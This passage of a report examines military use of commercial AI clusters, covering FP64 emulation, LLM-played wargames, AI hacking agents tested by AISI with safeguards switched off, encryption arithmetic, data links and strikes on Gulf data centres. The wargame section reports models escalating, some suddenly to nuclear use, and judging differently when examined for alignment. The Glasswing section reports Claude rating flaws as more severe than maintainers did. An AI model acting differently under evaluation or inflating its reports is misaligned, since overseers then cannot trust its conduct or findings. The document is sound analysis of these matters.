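Software can get FP64 accuracy out of low-precision units, at least for multiplying matrices. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which works rather like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a device that accepts only two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products, shifted into their proper places, add up to the exact answer:

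6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

The number of products grows with the square of the number of pieces. A newer version, Ozaki II, avoids this by using remainders. For example, dividing 13 by 5, 7 and 9 leaves remainders of 3, 6 and 4, and dividing 17 by the same numbers leaves 2, 3 and 8. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing again by 5, 7 and 9 leaves 1, 4 and 5. The only number below 315 with those remainders is 221, which is 13 × 17. By Matsuoka's formula, the 8-bit units need about 37 matrix products to replace one in FP64.

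*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed on a consumer graphics card that 8-bit floating-point units can emulate 64-bit (FP64) matrix multiplication. In October 2025 Nvidia added a version of this method to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic. The software sets the number of bits needed for FP64 accuracy based on the input numbers, and uses the chip's own FP64 units if emulation wouldn't help. Nvidia reports that Quantum Espresso, a program for studying materials, ran 1.5 times as fast with these automatic settings. With only 39 bits it ran nearly three times as fast, and the results still agreed to 12 digits. Nvidia ran the test on a chip with weak FP64 units, so an H100 would gain less.

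The first cuBLAS version relied on 8-bit integer units, which Nvidia cut by a factor of 24 in the B300, so a B300 needs the floating-point version. Matsuoka calculates that this version could reach 135 teraflops, about a hundred times the speed of the chip's own FP64 units. At that rate, 100,000 B300s would do 13.5 exaflops, far more than El Capitan. But the 135 teraflops figure comes from a mathematical model, and actual performance may be much lower. The same model gives 473 teraflops for Rubin, more than twice the 200 that Nvidia advertises.

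Emulation works much less well on other kinds of calculation:

- Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, common in simulations of turbulence, would take a B300 63 to 87 milliseconds on a grid of about a billion points, by Matsuoka's estimate. The chip's memory could support 13 milliseconds.
- Sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, give the chip so little arithmetic per number that converting the numbers takes longer than multiplying them. Matsuoka would leave this work to the native FP64 units for now. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) proposes faster ways to convert the numbers, mainly for large dense matrices.
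- Ill-conditioned problems, in which a tiny error in the input causes a large error in the answer, can defeat emulation, according to AMD's objections in TechBriefly (2026).

AMD also objects to the extra memory that emulation uses. Lockwood, in *Ozaki scheme*, considers this a real problem because many simulations already fill the memory they have. AMD has a competing product to sell, the MI430X, which will do 200 teraflops of FP64 without emulation, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*. Still, the blast simulation above contains hardly any large matrix products, so emulation in cuBLAS would do little for it.

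### Replacing physics with a trained model

A surrogate is a neural network that imitates a physics simulation. Engineers run the simulation many times, train the network on the results, and use the network for new cases. The network uses the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do best, so a cluster of B300s suits it very well.

Weather forecasting is the most successful example. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on about 40 years of weather records, which took about four weeks on 32 TPUs. The model can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. A military weather service could therefore run thousands of slightly different forecasts on a small part of a cluster to estimate the chance of a clear night.

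Weapons are harder to model because no one has 40 years of records for a new warhead or an unfamiliar bunker. Engineers have to generate the training data with the physics program, which again requires FP64. A surrogate can also be badly wrong about cases unlike those it was trained on.

A safer method is to use the network to choose which cases get a full calculation. *Pandemic drugs at pandemic speed* describes a search for COVID-19 drugs that worked this way. A machine-learning model proposed molecules, and a quick program tested how thousands of them might fit four of the virus's proteins. The researchers then ran several hundred compute-intensive physics calculations on the best candidates, and only 19 comparisons with another detailed method. Engineers could search for the best missile fin shape in the same way.

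### Wargames played by language models

Language models can play the commanders and heads of state usually played by people in a wargame. This doesn't need many chips. If eight models use 10,000 tokens each per turn, a 20-turn game takes 1.6 million tokens, and 10,000 games take 16 billion, fewer than Maven used on its busiest day in the Iran war. At DeepSeek's rate, 100 GPUs could run all 10,000 games in about nine hours.

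The value of the results is much less clear. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf models played eight countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first and tended towards arms races, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. Some escalation was sudden, even nuclear, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

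Another 2024 study, summarised in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), compared models with national security experts in a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious fault in a tool for predicting what a particular enemy will do.

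The outcome of a simulation also depends on which company's model is used, so a planning staff could get a different result by switching suppliers. In a test with 400 scenarios, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when that was ruinous.

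Most of these models are now old, and *AI Arms and Influence* found sophisticated reasoning in newer ones during simulated nuclear crises. But a model that reasons well may still choose differently from leaders in Beijing, and there have been too few real nuclear crises to check its choices against. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises another problem, because test results may not predict how a model will play if its judgements change when researchers examine its values. Running 10,000 games averages out luck but does not remove any bias in the model.

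Training officers is a safer use, because an odd move by the enemy does little harm in an exercise and may even be instructive. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such simulations as promising under human control, but warns against overconfidence in the models. Using the models in real planning is riskier. The Pentagon is already testing AI for planning in a prototype called Thunderforge, which Breaking Defense (2025) describes as an attempt to save staff officers hundreds of hours of gathering and analysing data.

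### The supercomputers of March 2020

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is a real case of owners turning large computers over to an emergency. It began when IBM's research director called the White House science office to offer help, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres. The organisers' own account, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), gives the dates:

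- 11–12 March 2020: IBM and others start discussing how to help.
- 17 March: the White House science office gives its active support.
- 22 March: the president announces the consortium.
- 24 March: the first researchers apply.
- 26 March: the first project starts.
- 9 May: the number of proposals reaches 100.

The founding members offered over 300 petaflops. Within several months, 43 members had more than 600 petaflops and 50,000 GPUs between them. About 15,000 GB200s, less than a third of an Abilene building, would have the same peak speed in FP64.

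The organisers moved fast partly because they avoided contracts. Members agreed to a short statement that they would provide computing time free, at their own risk and without liability to each other. The consortium took applications through an existing National Science Foundation system that handled nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year. Researchers usually got onto a machine within a day or two of their project's approval. The machines needed little conversion because many already ran scientific programs for outside users.

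The consortium supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. The organisers call the direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects involving patients could have helped soonest, but they did less well than the basic science. Their researchers often had little experience with supercomputers, couldn't get or freely use patient data, and had weak links to hospitals and emergency services. More computing power would not have solved these problems, and a general staff that suddenly received a cluster could easily have the same ones.

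The organisers concluded that agreements, data and expert help should be in place before the next crisis, and proposed a standing national computing reserve. They also regretted that, without formal agreements, they could support only open, publishable work, a restriction that would have excluded nearly every military simulation.

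## Cyber operations

Cyber work is the easiest of the five military workloads to move onto a borrowed training cluster, because it needs little outside data and a delay of hours is usually acceptable. In a British test in November 2026, an AI agent typically broke into a hardened imitation of a company network using about as much computing as two GPUs provide in 15 hours. A 100,000-GPU cluster could run tens of thousands of such agents at once. Such a cluster still couldn't guess a modern encryption key, and people already repair software flaws much more slowly than AI models find them.

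Four kinds of cyber work can use a lot of computing:

- Finding software flaws. A language model reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail, and runs it to check. Older tools called fuzzers feed a program millions of slightly damaged inputs and record which ones crash it.
- Writing and testing fixes. The model changes the code, rebuilds the program, and checks that the flaw has gone and everything else still works.
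- Sifting network logs for signs of an intruder.
- Attacking encryption, by guessing keys and passwords or by looking for a mathematical shortcut.

The computing needs of log analysis are the easiest to estimate. A large network might write a billion log entries a day, each about 50 tokens long. At DeepSeek's rate of 428 million tokens per GPU per day, a language model would need about 117 GPUs to read them all, though simple filters would normally discard most entries first. At 200 bytes per entry, sending the logs to the cluster would take a connection of less than 20 megabits a second.

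### What more tokens buy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how an agent's success at hacking tasks depends on its token budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

Returns from additional tokens fall quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens each and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of 25 percentage points, or about 5.4 per doubling. If that trend continued, going from 50 million to 500 million tokens would add only another 18 points.

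Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

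*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents' performance did not level off with more tokens, up to 100 million. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. They may help less with other kinds of tasks.

The newest results come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

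A real target would be harder in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Results on real software are also more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used programs and mobile systems, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

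### From tokens to GPU-hours

AISI's larger tests allow 100 million tokens per run. At DeepSeek's rate, that takes 0.23 GPU-days, or 5.6 GPU-hours.

Prices provide a rough check. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, which works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. If a developer rents chips at that price and doesn't sell below cost, the price of a run sets an upper limit on the GPU time it used. The first three prices below come from The Decoder, and the last two come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

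| Run | Price | GPU-hours that price would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 0.2 |
| 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 | $46 | 9 |
| 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 16 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, median | $168 | 32 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra, median | $429 | 81 |

Caching of repeated input probably explains why the DeepSeek run is so cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so 32 GPU-hours is equivalent to about two GPUs running throughout. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs could run about 48,000 such attacks at once.

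A government could use that many GPUs if it wanted to search a lot of software at once. Suppose it gave agents a billion tokens for each of 10,000 programs. Processing those 10 trillion tokens would take 100,000 GPUs under six hours at DeepSeek's rate, or a little over two days with a model that needs ten times as much chip time per token. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need between 23 days and eight months, so the larger cluster could make a difference in a short war.

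### Processors to run the software

The agent also needs somewhere to run the program it is examining, and GPUs run ordinary software poorly. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6's ability to find software flaws, the model worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Crash-monitoring tools in the virtual machine showed whether a suspected flaw was real.

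Fuzzing runs almost entirely on CPUs. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in programs that fuzzers had tested over the years using millions of hours of CPU time. A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs has about 3.6 million CPU cores, or 36 per GPU. If those cores were used only for fuzzing, they could complete 5 million core-hours in about an hour and a half.

Whether there are enough cores for agents depends on the model. At Zero Energy's prices, each agent would have more than 70 cores. With a light model, one GPU can generate text for nearly 90 agents at the speed DeepSeek gives its users, leaving each agent less than half a core. An agent that has to rebuild an operating system after every change could keep dozens of cores busy for many minutes. The GPUs would then sit idle while programs compiled, and the operator would do better to connect the agents to ordinary cloud servers, which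 are plentiful.

The type of processor also matters, because the GB200's cores use the Arm design found in phones, while most Windows servers and many military systems use Intel's x86 design. Arm cores can emulate x86 ones, but slowly. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server has 112 x86 cores, so an older site might suit this part of the work better.

### More flaws found than fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. The public ledger that Anthropic (2026) keeps covers flaws in open-source programs, many of which volunteers maintain. On 2 November it stood as follows:

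| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The firms have reviewed about 900 candidates a month since April, and at that pace the remaining 31,600 would take almost three years. More GPUs would add candidates to the backlog without speeding up human review.

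Maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws, up from 421 two months earlier, in September. That is about 100 a month, still far behind the rate of discovery. Critics think the record is worse than the ledger suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates rose by nearly 12,000. But VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only entries that the ledger marks "fixed". The figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to Anthropic (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

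The quality of the reports is a more serious problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

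AISI described a similar experience searching its own systems for flaws. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, but AISI's most experienced engineers had to judge which reports were important.

AI models can both find flaws and write fixes, but someone has to check the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six complex flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes to an attack or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and companies with paid engineers can move faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported in its account of Glasswing's first weeks that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

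Attackers avoid most of this delay because they need only one exploitable flaw, can test it themselves, and don't need a maintainer to act. A sudden increase in computing power would therefore probably help a country's attackers more than its defenders in the first weeks of a war.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. That may be right in the long run, but the ledger suggests that defenders would currently gain more from extra engineers. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Congress that cyber defence depends on having the strongest models and secure computing to run them, but he didn't mention the people who would have to install the patches.

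### Guessing keys and passwords

An opinion article on Fox News, written around the start of President Trump's second term, calls for a national GPU supercomputer with "the power to break codes". The author discloses that he founded a company that supplies GPUs. If breaking codes means guessing the keys of modern encryption, such a computer would be far too weak to do it.

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose each GPU could test a trillion keys a second, far more than any GPU can today:

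- 100,000 GPUs × 10¹² keys a second = 10¹⁷ keys a second
- 3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 3.4 × 10²¹ seconds, or about 108 trillion years

On average the search would succeed halfway through, after 54 trillion years, almost 4,000 times the age of the universe. A million such clusters would still need 54 million years. Many systems use 256-bit keys, which would take 2¹²⁸ times as long to search.

Passwords are much weaker. A well-run system stores only a hash, or scrambled version, of each password. An attacker who steals the hashes can hash one guess after another until one matches. One GPU can try perhaps 100 billion guesses a second against a fast hashing method, but might try only 1,000 against one designed to be slow.

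| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random characters, fast method | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.7 seconds |
| 8 random characters, slow method | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 12 random characters, fast method | 5.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 108 trillion years |

Few people choose random passwords. Trying the billion most common passwords against one slow hash would take the cluster 10 seconds and a single GPU 12 days. Password cracking doesn't use the matrix units that make AI chips expensive, so gaming cards are about as good at it. An intelligence agency hardly needs a training cluster to exploit bad passwords, though one would be useful for breaking thousands of slow hashes quickly.

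### Better methods against encryption

Cryptographers worry much more about shortcuts than about guessing, and AI models found several shortcuts in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

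The fourth describes an attack on certain lattice problems. The attack's running time grows far more slowly with key size than that of an exponential search, but it needs a quantum computer, so no GPU cluster could carry it out. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the current US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

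Earlier that month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that some systems still use. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns breaking many keys together.

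RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key, though finding them is much easier than trying every key. Researchers who broke a 768-bit RSA key in 2009 used about 2,000 core-years of computing and estimated that a 1,024-bit key would be about a thousand times harder. Breaking one 1,024-bit key would therefore take about 2 million core-years, which the cluster's 3.6 million ordinary cores could in principle supply in about seven months. A method that spreads the work over many keys would help an attacker more than several extra clusters.

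A government's best cryptographic use of a training cluster may be to run models that look for such methods. The search may find nothing, and nobody can say how many GPU-hours it will take.

### What still limits the move

Little data has to reach the cluster before the work starts. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers, takes up less than 2 gigabytes and would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under two seconds. Only live network defence needs quick answers, and a delay of a tenth of a second won't matter for an agent that works for 15 hours. The agents also work separately, so they can run on any free racks. The newest chips aren't essential, since the National Security Agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos on older ones.

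Targets for the agents to test are harder to supply than chips. An enemy's air-defence software isn't on the internet, and the agents can't test it without a copy. A realistic copy of a network also takes time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra then solved in a median of 15.4 hours.

The military would need the developer's cooperation as well as its hardware, because the public versions of the models restrict help with hacking. AISI tested the models with these cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved security users, according to Thesis9.

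Isolation is harder on a shared site. The agents write and run attack code, which must not reach the owner's network or the internet by accident. In AISI's search of its own systems, an AI model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user get into other users' work and data. AISI has since fixed the problem, but a military tenant sharing a cluster with a commercial one would have to assume that the cluster has similar flaws.

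The need for secrecy may rule out sharing the cluster. The programs that a government loads into it show whose systems the government plans to attack, and the results show which flaws it knows about. If an engineer at the data centre could read and leak either, the enemy could repair the flaws before the government used them.

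## Location, data links and exposure to attack

Data takes about a fifth of a second to travel from a ship in the western Pacific to a cluster in Texas and back, while the model may take 20 seconds to write an answer. Distance therefore matters little for language-model work. Bandwidth is a bigger problem, because the ship's satellite link carries thousands of times less data than the networks inside the cluster. Links and data centres are also targets. Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and six months later Amazon said it could not restore the data held only in one of its three UAE zones.

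### From a ship to a chip

Suppose the crew of a warship near Japan wants a cluster in Texas to examine video from the ship's cameras and drones. The ship sends the video to a satellite in low orbit, which may pass it to other satellites by laser until one is within range of a shore station. The video then travels through undersea and land fibre to the data centre, over the front-end network to a server, and into a GPU. The answer comes back the same way.

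| Leg | Bandwidth | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ship to satellite to shore station | 30–50 Mbit/s, up to 1 Gbit/s with several antennas | about 50 ms |
| Fibre from Japan to the United States | 100 Gbit/s for one rented channel | 143 ms |
| Front-end network to one server | 200 Gbit/s | under 1 ms |
| Server to GPU | about 500 Gbit/s | under 0.1 ms |

The ship's bandwidth comes from Army Recognition's *USS Abraham Lincoln achieves high speed internet with Starlink satellites*, which describes a system the US Navy has tried on that aircraft carrier. The fibre delay is the August 2026 average from Hatsnet's *Tokyo, Japan → Ashburn, USA RTT*. Abilene is slightly closer to Tokyo than Ashburn, Virginia, is. Light would take about 106 of those 143 milliseconds to make the round trip, so better equipment couldn't shorten the delay much. The other figures are typical values or estimates.

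At 50 megabits a second, the satellite link has by far the lowest capacity of any leg, a two-thousandth of the fibre channel's. That is still about a thousand times what the transcripts of 400 voice channels would need. If a compressed video feed takes 5 megabits a second, the ship can send ten feeds with one antenna or 200 with the full gigabit, but it could not send even one raw recording from a wideband radio receiver.

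Satellite photographs avoid this bottleneck because they come down at ground stations that already have fibre. The survey of 10 million square kilometres a day produces 55 terabytes daily, or about 5 gigabits a second on average. One rented channel could easily carry that.

Older military satellites add more delay because they orbit 35,888 kilometres above the Earth, according to Seawaves' *US Navy transforms fleet communication with SpaceX's Starlink*. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and back down, and the reply takes as long, so the satellite leg takes 0.48 seconds instead of 0.05. With the fibre, the round trip takes about 0.6 seconds.

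### Which jobs can wait

A 400-token answer takes 20 seconds at the speed DeepSeek gives its users. A network delay of a fifth of a second adds 1 per cent to that, and the delay over the slower satellite adds 3 per cent. Queueing at a busy cluster could easily add more.

Agents are more sensitive to network delay if their files and programs are on the ship. An agent that waits 0.2 seconds for the network at each of 1,000 steps loses more than three minutes. Copying the files to the cluster first would avoid nearly all of that delay.

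| Job | Effect of a 0.2-second delay | Suitable for a distant cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff questions and document summaries | 1% of a 20-second answer | Yes |
| Searching satellite images | Negligible | Yes |
| Simulation, cyber work, retraining | Negligible | Yes, once the inputs are there |
| Finding objects in live drone video | Small | Only for as many feeds as the link carries |
| Steering a drone at 50 metres a second | It flies 10 metres | No |
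| Aiming at a missile doing 1,000 metres a second | It flies 200 metres | No |
| Warning of a long-range missile | Small | Only as a second opinion |

The US Air Force has flown large drones from Nevada by satellite for years. This is consistent with the table because the aircraft's own autopilot keeps it stable and, because of the delay, crews near the runway have traditionally handled take-off and landing. A distant cluster could choose where a drone goes next, but a chip on board would have to steer it around obstacles such as trees.

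For missile warning, the delay makes almost no difference, because a long-range missile flies for many minutes. But the warning has to arrive every time, including when the enemy has just jammed the satellite link or cut the power to the data centre.

### Moving a petabyte

Some jobs need a large archive on site before they can start. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. On a link of 100 gigabits a second:

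8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits a second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

| Link | Time for one petabyte |
|---|---|
| 50 Mbit/s (a ship with one antenna) | 5 years |
| 1 Gbit/s (a ship with several antennas) | 93 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 9 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 22 hours |
| 400 Gbit/s | 5.6 hours |

These times assume that the transfer has the whole link to itself and never stalls. The data can also be flown over on disks. Fifty 20-terabyte disks hold a petabyte, and if each reads and writes 250 megabytes a second, filling them all at once takes 22 hours. With 14 hours for the flight from Japan and another 22 to copy the data off, the job takes about two and a half days, which is faster than a 10-gigabit line but slower than a 100-gigabit one.

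A year of imagery from the satellite survey is about 20 petabytes. Copying it at 400 gigabits a second would take 4.6 days, longer than the 3.7 days that 10,000 B200s would need to search it with a vision-language model. A government that expected to borrow a cluster for this work would benefit from storing a copy of the archive nearby before the war.

It's often easier to send the model to the data. A 2-terabyte language model is a five-hundredth the size of a petabyte of data and would reach a ship in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. A 100-megabyte object detector would take 16 seconds at 50 megabits a second. The Navy's satellite internet is also useful for sending models. In TWZ's *How life aboard a Navy aircraft carrier changed when high-speed internet arrived*, White, who largely conceived the internet programme and tested it aboard the Abraham Lincoln, argues that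 transferring large files makes a ship readier for combat.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal divides work among three tiers by distance. The GPU counts below assume Fairwater's 140 kilowatts per rack and leave out cooling. The last column is an inference from each tier's jobs.

| Tier | Power | GPUs | Planned jobs | Could a distant commercial cluster do them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
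| National centres | 100 MW or more | 50,000 or more | Training very large models on classified data | Yes, on hardware alone |
| Regional centres | 10 MW or more | 5,000 or more | Adapting models to a region's equipment and dialects | Mostly, while the links hold |
| Mobile units | up to 1 MW | up to 500 | Analysing video and signals near the front | No, though it could train their models |

The Abilene campus would match eight national centres of the minimum size. Stanley told Congress that the national centres, the top tier, would stand beside new power plants on military bases. He also said the department would use commercial capacity "that is already available today" while it builds the centres, because new infrastructure has taken three to five years in the past.

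The regional centres are harder to replace because they retrain models and also connect the national centres to units at the front. A cluster in Texas could retrain a model on Pacific radar data and send back the weights, but it can't connect a unit in the Pacific to the national centres once the cables across the ocean are cut.

A mobile unit has to work without any data connection. Stanley listed trucks, trains, ships and backpacks as places to put such units. A machine that draws half a megawatt or more won't fit in a backpack, so the tier must include some very small machines.

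Funding for the Pentagon's AI supercomputing Arsenal is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the request covers hardened, accredited data centres at several sites and their first GPUs. The Pentagon's wider budget counted on $350 billion from a special budget bill, which was to provide at least some of the Arsenal's funding. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that senior Republicans in charge of spending had dismissed the idea by July. Lackey's company sells planning software to the military and wants Congress to fund software, but the lawmakers' doubts are public. Delays to the centres would strengthen the case for borrowing commercial clusters.

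In November 2026 the Army took a cheaper approach and offered companies land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would lease the land and that the Army will consider only data centres that bring their own power plants. Such a site would be as far from the Pacific as any other in the American interior, but it would be inside a base's fence and have its own electricity.

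### When the link fails

Companies already sell small data centres for use at the front. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Armada has put one of its Galleon units on a US Navy warship as an intelligence server. *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing* (Novelly, 2026) describes a similar project by the weapons maker Anduril and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Stanley said in May that his office was installing Maven-linked equipment with forward units in the Middle East and had four more data nodes on the way.

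The 500 GPUs in a full 1-megawatt unit could handle ten times the load of Maven's busiest day at DeepSeek's rate, or a thousand drone feeds at full resolution. Even one eight-GPU H200 server, which draws about 10 kilowatts, has enough memory for DeepSeek's V3.

The main difficulty with mobile units is supplying them with power. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 1-megawatt unit at full load would need about 6,500 litres a day. Trucks would have to carry that fuel to the front, and the unit's heat would help an enemy find it. According to C4ISRNET's *Power generation challenges could overshadow Stargate AI initiative* (2025), the Pentagon has been developing a portable nuclear reactor, Project Pele, that would supply 1 to 5 megawatts for at least three years. One such reactor could run one to five mobile units, whereas a 100-megawatt national centre would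 need at least 20 reactors.

Jamming can slow a connection without cutting it. If it reduced the ship's link to 1 megabit a second, a 10,000-token report of about 40 kilobytes would still go through in a third of a second, but the link couldn't carry even one 5-megabit video feed. The ship could process its video on board and send the cluster a list of what it found. It could also try another network. TWZ's *Starlink Now Being Deployed On U.S. Navy Warships* reports that the Navy's system works with OneWeb and military satellites as well as Starlink.

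Cut cables affect many users at once. Satellites can carry text in place of a cable, but they can't carry petabytes of data. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, points out that data centres have multiplied in recent years while the number of separate international fibre routes has not kept up. Damage to those routes could make it hard to move work to a data centre that is still running. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea alone, and that they carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa.

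The practical safeguard for a unit that relies on a distant cluster is to keep a smaller model on a local server, with local copies of the unit's documents and conversations. If the link fails, the unit loses access to the context cached on the cluster, so the local model would have to read those copies before it could continue the work.

### The strikes in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few very large ones.

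AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up if one site has a fire or power failure. The drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones together, and the usual plans for moving work between zones failed. Three large banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

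AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions. Some couldn't, because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. They had to wait for the damaged sites to recover, although there were working machines in Europe and the United States. Armed forces could face the same problem if their security rules allow only one site to hold a particular set of data.

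Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cites a Financial Times report that a strike damaged AWS's operations in Bahrain again around the start of April. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the central infrastructure there, though w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from AWS.

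Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS announced in mid-September that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach, and AWS was working to replace the damaged infrastructure.

Nobody has shown that the strikes hurt US military computing. Maven runs on AWS, but Gorman says AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States. Iran probably had broader motives than hurting military computing. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings were doing military work, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life.

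According to RUSI's legal analysis, an enemy may lawfully attack a data centre that serves both civilians and armed forces if the attack meets certain conditions, including that the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. A government that took over one hall of a commercial campus could therefore make the site a lawful target while the owner's staff and customers were still using the rest. The enemy couldn't easily tell from outside which hall the government was using.

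### Sites without backup power

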